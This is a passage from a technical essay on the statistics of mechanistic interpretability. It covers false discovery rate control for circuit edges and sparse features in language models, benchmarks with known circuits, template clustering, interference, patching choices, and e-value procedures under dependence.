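(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

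The cut-off was 0.158. With 129 features above it, at most 11 could have been below −0.158, since 12/129 is 9.3% and 13/129 would be just over 10%.

This is an elegant way to control the FDR without computing a p-value for each feature. But the null hypothesis is that a feature is independent of the label, given the other 511 features. The labels are people's judgements of the reviews, not Pythia's output. The study never used Pythia to classify a review or changed any of its activations, so the regression would give the same result even if none of the 129 features affected the rest of the network.

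Enkhbayar acknowledges in the limitations that association with the labels does not necessarily mean causal importance. Elsewhere the paper presents the method as a way to identify "genuine computational features", which doesn't follow from the test. A valid test of association would also find sentiment in a BERT model with random weights. One study that Méloux and colleagues review used sparse autoencoders and found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights.

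The FDR guarantee is also in some doubt, because it requires knowing the joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar generated the twins as if the features followed a multivariate normal distribution, but sparse features are usually exactly zero, and a normal variable almost never is. One of the ten highest-ranked features was active on only 5% of the inputs, so swapping it with its twin would be easy to notice, which violates the first condition. It's hard to know how much this changes the false share without a simulation using realistic sparse features.

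The regression includes only the 512 most active features in the dictionary. Selecting them this way doesn't bias the test, since it ignores the labels, but a selected feature may only be a proxy for one of the 32,256 features left out.

I would also discount two of the paper's other conclusions. It says that about 75% of the 512 features carry no relevant signal, but missing the cut-off is not evidence of that. The paper reports that 332 features have positive W, so 180 have negative or zero W. Useless features should fall on both sides about equally, so they can explain only about 180 of the positive ones. At least 150 or so features therefore seem to carry some signal, including some that the method did not select. The paper also reports that the selected features have W-values 5.4 times as large as the typical size among the rest. Because the method selects features with large W-values,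 a gap like this would appear even in noise.

Testing whether the model uses these features would require patching them and measuring the effect on its output. Each of the four null hypotheses for edges could then be applied to features too.

### Networks with known circuits

Checking a stated FDR requires a case where we know which null hypotheses are true. Tan and colleagues write that they know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers, so researchers instead build networks around known circuits.

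Tracr, the program that produced the two compiled models Shi and colleagues tested, is one way to do this. But its models are a poor test of error rates. Most of their weights are exactly zero, so patching an edge outside the circuit will usually change nothing on any prompt, and even a flawed test would be unlikely to report the edge.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides a more realistic set of 86 small transformers, most of them based on Tracr programs. The researchers assigned each step of a program to a component of a new transformer. During training, they replaced that component's activation with its value from another input, made the matching replacement in the program, and rewarded the transformer for matching the program's output. An earlier version of the training did only this, and components outside the intended circuit ended up influencing the output.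 Gupta and colleagues therefore also replaced activations outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. The resulting weights look much more like those of normally trained transformers.

These models show why the null hypothesis must be chosen before an edge can be called a false discovery. Training makes the effects outside the circuit small but not exactly zero. For tasks with numerical outputs, Gupta and colleagues count an intervention as having an effect only if the output moves by at least 0.05. The benchmark's definition of a circuit is therefore closest to a null hypothesis that the effect is below some minimum size. A researcher who tested for "no effect" with enough prompts could correctly reject that null for many edges outside the circuit, and the benchmark would still count those edges as false discoveries.

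The type of patch matters for the same reason. Patching components outside the circuits with means or with activations from other inputs had little or no effect, but patching some of them with zeros had an effect. Gupta and colleagues see this as a possible sign that the circuits are not entirely true, or as another sign that zero is an unreliable replacement. Their training also intervenes on whole components, so it does not directly rule out an extra edge between two components within the circuit.

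The benchmark also has fewer usable models than its total suggests. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 models because their circuits duplicated those of 8 others, and one more because the released model was defective. To enlarge the set, they applied the same training to 30 more programs, but only 8 of the resulting transformers reproduced their program's behaviour. For ordinary language models, where the circuit is unknown, they recommend measures such as faithfulness and point to MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues. Faithfulness scores the circuit as a whole, so it can't be used to count false edges.

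Even when the true circuit is known, researchers usually report a measure that doesn't show what share of the selected edges are false. Tan and colleagues, for example, chose a version of their graph-learning method by cross-validation, and it had a median AUROC of 0.946 on 16 test cases. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. When the circuit contains only a small fraction of the edges, AUROC can be high even if most of the selected edges are false. Their largest test graph has 1,520 edges. If 10 of them formed the circuit, and a cut-off selected 9 of those and 5% of the others, the list would contain 9 true edges and about 75 false ones, so 89% of it would be false.

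Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) come closer to what is needed in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, because they count the false edges. They tested three methods on the 16 main InterpBench models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to approximate the effect of patching each edge, and EAP-ig refines it. Their own method, CircuitLasso, uses a sparse regression to predict later activations from earlier ones, without intervening.

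They report precision, the share of selected edges that are correct, averaged over the models. They score precision as 0 when a method selects no edges, whereas the FDR convention treats an empty list as having no false discoveries. Their results for each model make it possible to recalculate using that convention.

| Method | Average precision as reported | Average false share, counting empty lists as 0 |
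|---|---|---|
| EAP | 51.4% | 29.8% |
| EAP-ig | 85.2% | 14.8% |
| CircuitLasso (linear) | 70.5% | 10.7% |

EAP-ig has the highest precision of the three methods, but CircuitLasso has the lowest false share. CircuitLasso selected no edges for three of the models, and all its false edges came from two others. A method can have a low FDR because it selects few edges. All three methods missed many more edges than they wrongly added.

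These figures do not test whether the methods control the FDR. None of the methods was set to a target FDR, so there is no target to compare with the realised rate. The circuits have only 2 to 8 edges, so a single mistake can change a model's share of false edges by as much as 50 percentage points. The figures are also averages over different networks, whereas an FDR guarantee concerns the average over repetitions of one experiment.

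No published study appears to have set a target FDR for circuit edges and measured the share of selected edges that were false. The experiment would be fairly simple. For each InterpBench model, a researcher could draw 200 prompts, test every edge against a stated minimum, apply BH at 10%, and record the false share. Over a thousand repetitions with new prompts, the false share should average at most 10%.

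If the null hypothesis is that an edge's effect is below a minimum, a large enough sample can show which discoveries are false in any network, even one without a built-in circuit. Only the reported edges need to be re-measured. Re-measuring 300 edges of GPT-2 small on 100,000 new prompts each would take 30 million short runs, a modest job for one modern graphics processor. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error would be about 0.00016, small enough to classify nearly every edge as above or below the minimum. Repeating this for several lists of reported edges would show whether the promised FDR holds for that model and task.

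### Negative controls

Biologists check their error rates without knowing which effects are real for every gene. In single-cell CRISPR screens, they disrupt different stretches of DNA in thousands of cells and test which genes become more or less active. Some cells receive guide molecules that match nothing in the genome. Any effect found for these guides is false, so biologists use them to estimate how often ordinary variation between cells produces a false discovery.

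The direct equivalent in a network would be an edge that can't influence the output. It would fail as a control for the same reason as the silent edges in Tracr models. Patching such an edge has an effect of exactly zero every time, whereas cells with a useless guide still differ from one another. A good control for edges needs effects that vary realistically around an average of zero.

*SeqMaestro* (2026), a system that looks for predictive features in DNA sequences, gets this variation by randomly shuffling the labels in real data and rerunning the analysis. The analysis should then report no features, and the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. An empty list is informative only if the analysis can detect effects of comparable size, so a second control simulates labels that depend on five real features and checks that the analysis finds them. This second control can't measure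 false discoveries, because other features that correlate with the five are also truly associated with the simulated labels.

For edges, a researcher could scramble signs instead of labels. Patching gives a table with one row per prompt and one column per edge. The researcher would toss a coin for each prompt and, on tails, reverse the sign of every effect in its row. Each edge's average would then differ from zero only by chance, but edges that had large effects on the same prompts would still have them. BH at 10% should report any edges in at most 10% of such tables. Adding 0.05 to every entry in fifty of the columns would create fifty real effects, so every other reported edge would be false. The researcher could measure both the share of reported edges that are false and the share of real effects found, with the noise of a real language model.

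The coin tosses make the distribution of effects symmetric by reversing half of them, and standard tests work better on symmetric data. Real effects can be skewed, as when an edge matters only for a few names and its effects are near zero on most prompts but large, and in the same direction, on the rest. A procedure that fails this control is unreliable, but one that passes could still report too many false edges when real effects are skewed.

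## Are interventions on a network a randomised experiment?

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment. Most patching experiments don't assign treatment at random, and they don't need to in order to separate an edge's effect from other influences. But a p-value still requires a source of randomness, which in patching is how the researcher samples prompts and replacement values.

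### Both outcomes on every prompt

A doctor can see how a patient does with a drug or without it, but not both at once. Comparing people who took the drug with people who didn't can mislead, because the groups may differ in other ways, such as how ill they were at the start. Statisticians call this confounding. Random allocation removes it on average, because the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on anyone's health.

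A researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, patching one edge the second time. Because the network is deterministic, the difference between the two outputs is exactly the effect of the patch on that prompt, so there is no confounding for randomisation to remove.

Seeing both outcomes for each prompt also greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. Suppose an edge's effect averages 0.012 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the logit difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 across prompts. With 100 prompts, each run both ways, the standard error is 0.005. A design like a drug trial's, with the edge patched on a random half of the prompts and left alone on the other half, would need about 360,000 prompts to reach the same standard error.

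In a trial, random allocation can also provide a way to calculate the p-value. If the drug does nothing, each patient would have had the same outcome either way, so a statistician can reshuffle the labels "treated" and "untreated" and count how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. This works even if the patients are volunteers who don't represent a wider population. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary patching, because nothing is randomly allocated. The researcher already knows the exact average effect for the prompts in the experiment, so a p-value only helps with prompts the researcher did not run.

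### The population behind the p-value

Asiaee therefore asks researchers to state the estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. It is an average over a declared distribution of prompts and a declared intervention distribution. The intervention distribution is the rule for choosing which components to patch and what values to replace theirs with. For one edge in GPT-2 small, the estimand might be the average fall in the logit difference when the edge carries its value from a random sentence with three unrelated names. The average would cover prompts made from a specified set of templates and list of names.

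The p-value applies only to that population, so it doesn't cover sentences from books or a GPT-2 small model trained from a different random initialisation.

Some of these populations are small enough to test in full. Miller and colleagues describe the standard indirect object dataset as having 15 sentence templates, with the two names in either order. With 100 names and nothing else varying, that makes 100 × 99 × 15 × 2 = 297,000 sentences. A researcher who ran them all, patching with a fixed mean, would know an edge's average effect exactly, leaving nothing to test. If a researcher instead picks the prompts by hand, there is no random sample, and the p-value refers to a hypothetical population of similar prompts.

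### A thousand prompts from twenty templates

A more common problem is that a dataset contains many prompts but few templates. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 20 templates, 50 from each. An edge's effects on two sentences that differ only in their names will often be similar, so the second sentence adds less information than a fresh one would. The intra-cluster correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is the share of the variation in the effect that lies between templates and not within them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which deals with safety tests built from templates, gives the standard correction:

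effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of prompts and m the number per template. If ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, and the 1,000 prompts carry the information of about 64 independent ones.

| Prompts from 20 templates | Prompts per template | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 100 | 5 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 64 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 66 |

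With 20 templates and a correlation of 0.3 between prompts from the same template, adding more prompts from those templates cannot raise the effective sample size above 20/0.3, or about 67. Spreading 1,000 prompts over 200 templates would raise it to about 455.

Ignoring the templates makes the standard error about four times too small. For edges whose effect averages zero over all possible templates but varies this much between them, a test at the 0.05 level would reject about 62% of the true null hypotheses. At 0.0009, roughly the BH cut-off for a list of 300 edges in GPT-2 small, it would still reject about 40%, and BH would fill the list with false edges. The false rejections also tend to occur together, because every edge is tested on the same 20 templates.

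The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, but several studies suggest that templates matter a lot. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants of the same task. Both circuits worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. One circuit found on prompts about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item.

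This doesn't always happen. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports an agreement circuit that scored 83% on a sufficiency test with the original template and 81–88% under every reported change to it except adding an adverb before the verb. For indirect objects, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that circuits in Pythia-160M group mainly by the detailed wording of the template, while Gemma's show no consistent link to templates. A researcher therefore has to estimate ρ for the model and edge being tested.

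Researchers can legitimately treat all 1,000 prompts as separate observations if they limit the claim to those 20 templates. The templates are then a fixed part of the population, and only the names are a random sample. The p-value will often be much smaller, but it supports a claim about 20 sentence patterns, not about identifying indirect objects in general. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much better, because there is no limit to the number of ways to phrase a task.

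For a claim about new templates, the simplest remedy is to average the effect within each template and treat the 20 averages as the data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies the same rule to model outputs, counting a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one cluster. In one of its experiments, treating every row as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

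*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for exam questions that come in groups. This method uses all the prompts but widens the margin of error when prompts from the same group deviate from the average together. It may be unreliable with 20 templates. In the simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

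Researchers can also resample whole templates. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied an early phase of training in which Pythia models prefer the wrong name on indirect object sentences. They suspected that heads that copy the repeated name were responsible, and replaced those heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name. To compute intervals for the effect, they repeatedly resampled templates with replacement, then prompts within each template. The logit difference improved by between 0.18 and 0.80 across the four models, and every interval excluded zero. On a stricter measure, which also required the right name to gain on a third name, only two of the four intervals excluded zero. They had chosen the heads using separate prompts, and the sentences that supplied the averages shared no names or templates with the test sentences.

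Testing at the level of templates makes it harder to obtain a long list of edges. If an edge's average effect has the same sign in all k templates, a sign test gives a p-value of 2/2ᵏ, so getting down to 0.0009 takes at least 12 templates. The standard dataset has 15, which is enough if the sign is the same in all of them, but one template with the opposite sign raises the p-value to 0.00098, just over the limit.

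The most convincing check is to repeat the test on templates not used in the search. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* did this for a result about indirect object heads, using three prompts from each of eight such templates. It set its criteria before collecting the data and reported how many templates met them.

### When components stand in for each other

In most trials, statisticians assume that treating one patient doesn't change another's outcome. Vaccine trials can violate this assumption, because an unvaccinated person is safer among vaccinated neighbours. Statisticians call this interference. Prompts don't interfere with each other, since each run starts afresh, but the components of a network do, so the effect of patching one edge can depend on the state of every other edge.

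Suppose heads A and B both write to the output, and the full model has a logit difference of 3. The table compares three ways the heads could work together.

| State of the heads | Either is sufficient | Both are necessary | Contributions add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A patched | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Only B patched | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both patched | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If either head alone is sufficient, testing the edges from A and B to the output one at a time shows an effect of exactly zero for each, as in the earlier network with two copies of its input. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that such overdetermination makes intervention studies systematically miss causes.

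Denoising would find both of these heads, but it misses a pair of heads when both are necessary, and noising finds such pairs. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use this difference to sort edges in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They label edges that only noising finds as parts of an AND gate, those that only denoising finds as parts of an OR gate, and those that both find as additive contributions. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, removing one edge of a supposed OR gate had little effect, as expected. They also report that OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function.

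This design is useful, but its labels need care in a statistical test. An edge gets the label "OR" partly because noising failed to find it, and noising can also miss an edge because there were too few prompts or the effect was small. Chen and colleagues also found that ordinary additive edges get the wrong label if one direction keeps many more edges than the other, so they recommend keeping the same number in each direction. Testing every edge in both directions also doubles the number of hypotheses for FDR control in GPT-2 small, from 32,491 to 64,982.

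In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backup heads in the indirect object circuit matter. Removing the three main name mover heads changed the logit difference by only 0.28 out of 2.57. When they also removed the eight known backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each head alone. They prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in every measurement of single components on the intact model. They therefore remove the main heads, test every other head again, and rank those heads by how much their effect has grown.

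This ranking placed a backup head above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. Removing random sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to about 40%, so the result depends on removing the right heads. Only 8 of the 141 candidates were backups, and the average precision of 0.557 implies that a list of discoveries taken from the top of the ranking would still include a good number of false ones. The researcher also has to know the main heads already, and should choose them on different prompts from those used for the second test.

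Removing an edge doesn't always trigger a backup. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed retrieval heads in Pythia models, and the selected backup heads increased their contribution. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to those backups had little effect on them. A test of these edges would therefore miss much of the relationship between the heads.

Backups may also be less dormant than the name suggests. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them are counterweights, which push against another component all the time and stop pushing when it is removed. They varied the strength λ of the upstream signal in steps instead of deleting it, and found that a downstream unit's contribution to the answer followed a straight line,

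contribution = own part + γλ,

with a negative slope γ for a counterweight. A unit that switched on only in an emergency would give a flat line and then a jump. In four language models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 units had a slope reliably different from zero, with the FDR controlled at 5%. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads within reach of the intervention followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. If this account is right, a two-sided test on the intact model could find many backups by their negative effects. It would miss those whose own part happens to cancel the slope.

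Interference is sometimes small, and researchers can measure it with four runs. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* computes

T = Y(both patched) − Y(only A patched) − Y(only B patched) + Y(both intact),

where Y is the logit difference. T is zero if the contributions add, −3 in the example where either head is sufficient, and +3 where both are necessary. For S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small, T was typically only 2.6% of the name mover's own effect, though in a typical run the largest single value reached 17%. But this experiment fixed the name mover's output by hand. It therefore shows that the two outputs combine almost additively, and leaves out any change that an S-inhibition head causes in what the name mover writes, which is its main job in the circuit.

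Testing every pair of edges this way is unrealistic, since GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs. Patching other edges at random while testing one of them would take less compute. In the example where either head is sufficient, patching B on a random half of the runs gives A an average effect of (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5, which a single-edge test would easily detect. This would be a randomised experiment, like a factorial trial that tests several drugs at once. But randomly patching half of all edges would probably destroy the behaviour. If the researcher instead patches each of the other edges with a small probability p, the average effect of A is only 3p. This average is also a different estimand from the effect of A in an otherwise intact network.

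### What the patch puts in

In a drug trial, everyone in the treatment group should receive the same treatment, but "patch this edge" can describe very different treatments. In 2024, Miller and colleagues listed six choices that define a patching experiment, including the replacement value, the token positions and the direction. They found that no two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same six choices, and concluded that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the kind of patching used to test it.

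Even a single rule, such as "replace with zero", can give a different dose on each prompt. Ahmad and colleagues measure the dose on a scale where +1 is the component's normal value on a prompt and −1 is its value on a partner prompt with the opposite answer. At 0, the midpoint, the component carries no information about which answer is right. If a component's value is 1 on a prompt and −1 on its partner, replacing it with zero puts it at the midpoint and removes the signal. If the values are 4 and 2, the midpoint is 3 and a value of zero lies at −3 on the scale, so the same patch inserts a signal for the wrong answer three times as strong as the partner prompt's. Averaging the effects over these two cases mixes two different treatments.

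Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate what a patch takes away from what it puts in. Deletion removes the information that a component had about the prompt. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or produce a combination of signals that it never met in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's value with the constant a that does the least damage on average:

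a* = the value of a that minimises E[loss(patched model, full model)].

No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants. Any extra damage from using zeros, means or values from other prompts must therefore be due to spoofing.

The extra damage was large. For the median head or MLP on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as values from random prompts and 33% as much as means. A component whose effect is five times the required minimum with zeros could therefore fall below that minimum with the optimal constant. To use Li and Janson's method, the researcher has to fit the constant by gradient descent and should test its effect on new prompts. The method also doesn't remove all spoofing, because any value may convey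 information to later components.

Values from real prompts can also mislead. Dahiya and Blondin avoided single donor prompts for their copying heads because the donor's name could compete with the wrong name, which would look like an improvement. In another experiment, they checked for this by replacing the model's internal state at the second mention of the repeated name, once with the state from a matched sentence and once with random noise of the same size. In Pythia-160M's early phase, the logit difference rose by 0.95 with the matched state and by 0.92 with noise. The effect evidently came from losing the original state, not from the content of the replacement.

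The result also depends on how much is patched. Asiaee compared a small image classifier with a simplified version of it while swapping internal values at random between images. The two models agreed 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Each figure is correct for the swap rate at which it was measured.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that these choices can also affect which of two circuits scores higher. They ran four search methods 30 times each on four tasks in pretrained language models, then compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same method. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They then measured its behaviour on another 100 prompts, which for three of the tasks meant how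 often it gave the same answer as the full model. When replacement values came from other prompts, the circuit with the better faithfulness score had worse behaviour in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. A similar problem appeared in the InterpBench models, whose circuits are known.

Many of these reversals are probably minor. The worse circuit was behind by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average, and with 100 test prompts one point is a single answer, so chance must explain some of the reversals. Over all methods, the reversal rate was 18.0% with values from other prompts, 27.6% with means and 41.2% with zeros. That comparison slightly favours values from other prompts, because Geng and colleagues always used them to measure behaviour. The prompts for the indirect object task came from a single template, so those results may not hold for other phrasings.

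Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit receive replaced signals from outside it, and a circuit can score well because it works well with those signals. To test this, they selected 100 reversals that occurred on both sets of prompts and had a gap in behaviour of at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged and restored the full model's signals on some of the excluded connections. In 96 of the 100 cases, faithfulness then ranked the better circuit higher on both sets.

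This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the problem, although 96 is a generous count because the search could try up to 50 random selections of signals for each case and needed only one success. It succeeded in 60 cases when it restored only about 5% of the groups of connections and had ten tries. Judging these figures would require knowing how often the same search overturns a correct preference. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored signals may also perform some of the circuit's computation.

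Because of context distortion, the null hypothesis for a single edge has to specify the state of the rest of the network. An edge may have a clear effect in the intact model and none inside an isolated circuit, or the reverse. ACDC deletes edges as it goes, so it measures each one in a network that is already partly patched, whereas each of the 32,491 tests in the running example starts from the intact model.

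A researcher who doesn't want a discovery to depend on one replacement value can test each edge with several and keep the largest p-value. If an edge has p-values of 0.0001 with values from other prompts, 0.0004 with means and 0.03 with the optimal constant, the researcher uses 0.03 in BH. This needs no extra correction, for the same reason that Li and Wang could keep the largest p-value across conditioning sets. The list of discoveries will be shorter, and each edge on it will have passed the test with every replacement value.

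## Can error rates be guaranteed for thousands of dependent tests?

BH's original guarantee assumes independent p-values, but researchers normally compute all 32,491 p-values from the same prompts. Procedures that work under any dependence require stronger evidence for each edge. Some also stay valid when a researcher looks at the results early or decides along the way what to test next.

### Why edge tests depend on one another

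Suppose a random sample of 200 sentences includes unusually many where the name mover heads attend strongly to "Mary". Patching any edge that feeds those heads will then have a larger effect than usual, so many of the measured average effects will be too high at once.

The network's structure adds to the dependence between tests. If head J's output varies mostly because of what head K sends it, patching the edge from K to J changes the score on each prompt by nearly as much as patching the edge from J to the output, so the two tests are nearly redundant. Effects can also move in opposite directions, since a component often helps most on the prompts where a component that counteracts it hurts most.

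A researcher can avoid this dependence by drawing a separate random set of prompts for each edge. Since only the sampling is random, the p-values are then independent however closely the edges are connected, and BH's original guarantee applies. But every patched run then needs its own two unpatched runs, one on the sentence itself and one on the sentence that supplies the replacement value, which triples the total number of runs. For a claim about new templates, each edge would also need its own templates.

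### Three procedures

When researchers reuse prompts, the guarantee depends on how the p-values are related. Ruodu Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, gives short proofs for the main cases. (This Wang did not write either GPT-2 small study.) BH keeps the FDR at or below its target if the p-values are independent or have a kind of positive dependence called PRDS. Roughly, PRDS means that when the p-value of a true null hypothesis is higher, the other p-values tend to be higher too.

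One-sided tests of normally distributed averages satisfy PRDS if none of the averages are negatively correlated. Counterweights make this condition doubtful for edges. Two-sided tests ignore the direction of an effect, but they don't always satisfy PRDS either. BH often works well in practice without PRDS, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Dependence can push BH's error rate above its target even with only two edges. Suppose both null hypotheses are true and the target is 10%. BH rejects something if either p-value is at most 0.05 or if both are at most 0.1. With independent p-values, the probability of this is exactly 0.1. Now suppose the p-values are never below 0.05 at the same time, but whenever one lies between 0.05 and 0.1, so does the other. Each p-value is still valid on its own. The first is below 0.05 with probability 0.05, as is the second, and both lie between 0.05 and 0.1 with probability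 0.05. These cases don't overlap, so BH makes a false discovery 15% of the time.

In the worst case, dependence among m tests multiplies BH's FDR bound by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. This factor is 1.5 for two tests and about 11 for 32,491, so the worst-case bound for BH at 10% on GPT-2 small is 110%, which is useless. In 2001, Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed dividing BH's limits by this sum. The resulting procedure (BY) controls the FDR under any dependence, but it is probably much too strict for edges, because the worst case requires a contrived pattern like the one above.

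Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, use e-values instead. An e-value can be understood as the payoff from a bet of 1 against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected payoff is at most 1, so a payoff of 1,000 is strong evidence against it. Their e-BH procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest rank k whose e-value is at least m/(kα), and rejects the top k hypotheses.

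The proof uses the fact that if e-BH rejects R hypotheses, each of them has an e-value E of at least m/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/m. Each false rejection adds 1/R to the share of rejections that are false. That share is therefore at most α/m times the sum of the e-values of all true null hypotheses. There are at most m of these, each with an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected share is at most α. The proof holds under any dependence between the e-values, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

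The table compares the three procedures for a researcher who reports 200 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges at an FDR of 10%. The last column gives how many prompts an edge with an average effect of 0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.05 needs for a 50% chance of meeting the limit.

| Procedure | Dependence allowed | Limit for 200 edges | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BH | Independence or PRDS | p below about 0.0006 | 204 |
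| BY | Any | p below about 0.00006 | 282 |
| e-BH | Any | e above about 1,625 | 297 |

The e-BH figure depends on how the researcher constructs the e-value. It uses a formula that Wang and Ramdas give for effects that are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. If x is the effect on one prompt, the e-value is

exp(λx − λ²x²/2),

where the researcher sets λ in advance. Multiplying over independent prompts gives an e-value for the edge, and averaging the results for λ and −λ covers both directions. The figure of 297 assumes the best λ for this edge. With half that λ, the edge needs about 396 prompts. With twice that λ, the e-value doesn't grow at all on average. A researcher can avoid some of this risk by setting λ from earlier prompts.

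Converting ordinary p-values into e-values is usually a worse option. Wang and Ramdas mention a simple conversion, 1/√p − 1, but a p-value must be about 0.0000004 to give an e-value of 1,625. That is far below what BY requires.

Statisticians have recently improved e-BH without weakening its guarantee. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) introduces a closed version that checks every group of hypotheses that might be the true nulls. For each group, the average e-value must be at least the share of rejections that would be false, divided by α. Suppose two edges have e-values of 30 and 9, and the target is 10%. Ordinary e-BH can reject both only if each reaches 10, so it rejects only the first. The closed version rejects both, because every group passes. If both nulls were true, the false share would be 1, and the average of 19.5 exceeds the required 10. If only one were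 true, the false share would be 1/2, and both 30 and 9 exceed the required 5. Sun and Wang (2026) prove in *Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values* that weighted versions of this procedure can match or improve on any other FDR procedure for e-values with unknown dependence. The weights can come from a preliminary dataset, so a researcher could favour edges that looked promising on earlier prompts.

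### Editing the list

A circuit should connect the input to the output, so a researcher may want to drop discovered edges that lie on no complete path. Dropping them can push the false discovery rate above the level that BH guarantees. If 20 of 200 discovered edges are false and the researcher drops 100 true ones, the false share rises from 10% to 20%.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a simple rule that allows such editing with e-values. Any set of S edges keeps the FDR guarantee if every e-value in it is above m/(Sα), and no comparable rule holds for p-values. If the researcher cut the list from 200 edges to 100, each remaining edge would need an e-value above about 3,249.

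A second filter can remove most of the results that BH keeps. In *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026) tracked how strongly each attention head in a video model concentrated on particular frames as training progressed. In their four main runs, BH at 5% kept between 226 and 496 heads. Also requiring a concentration score to rise by more than 0.1 left only 16 to 75. The 5% guarantee applies to the lists before this filter. If BH keeps 226 heads, about 11 may be false on average, and the guarantee does not limit how many of those are among the 16 that survive a filter. The filter probably helped here, because heads with small increases are more likely to be false, but testing the null hypothesis that the score rises by at most 0.1 would have made the requirement part of the test. Ha and colleagues treat their p-values as a screening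 tool because further checks suggested that the test rejects too often.

### A good average and a bad list

Even when BH's guarantee holds, a single list can contain many false discoveries if the tests are dependent. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) ran BH at 5% on thousands of biological datasets, simulated and real, in which every null hypothesis was true. In their simulations and DNA methylation data, BH reported nothing more than 95% of the time, as it should. But when the features were correlated, it occasionally reported as many as 20% of them. In data on about 65 metabolites, it sometimes reported about 85%.

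For GPT-2 small, 20% would be about 6,500 false edges. A researcher who found that many edges would assume at least some were real.

The same can happen when some effects are real. Suppose 200 edges have real effects, and BH finds all of them in every run. In nine runs out of ten it reports nothing else, and in the tenth it also reports 2,000 false edges. The share of false edges averages about 9% across runs, which meets a 10% target, but in one run out of ten it is 91%.

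In Kanduri and colleagues' comparison, BY produced fewer and less severe bursts of false discoveries, but it also found fewer real effects. A researcher can estimate the risk for a particular network by repeating the sign-reversal control and counting how often it produces a long list of false discoveries.

### Looking at the results early

Suppose a researcher tests an edge with no effect at the 0.05 level after every 100 prompts, up to 1,000, and stops at the first significant result. The probability of a false discovery is about 19%, because a p-value is valid only for the sample size the researcher planned.

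Betting removes this problem, because nobody can expect to profit from fair bets by choosing when to stop. If the capital starts at 1 and the null hypothesis is true, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the researcher checks it. The running capital is an e-value at any stopping time, so e-BH can use it. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, this holds even if the researcher uses earlier results to decide which hypothesis to collect data on next. Someone testing edges could therefore stop early on clear cases and use the remaining prompts for borderline ones.

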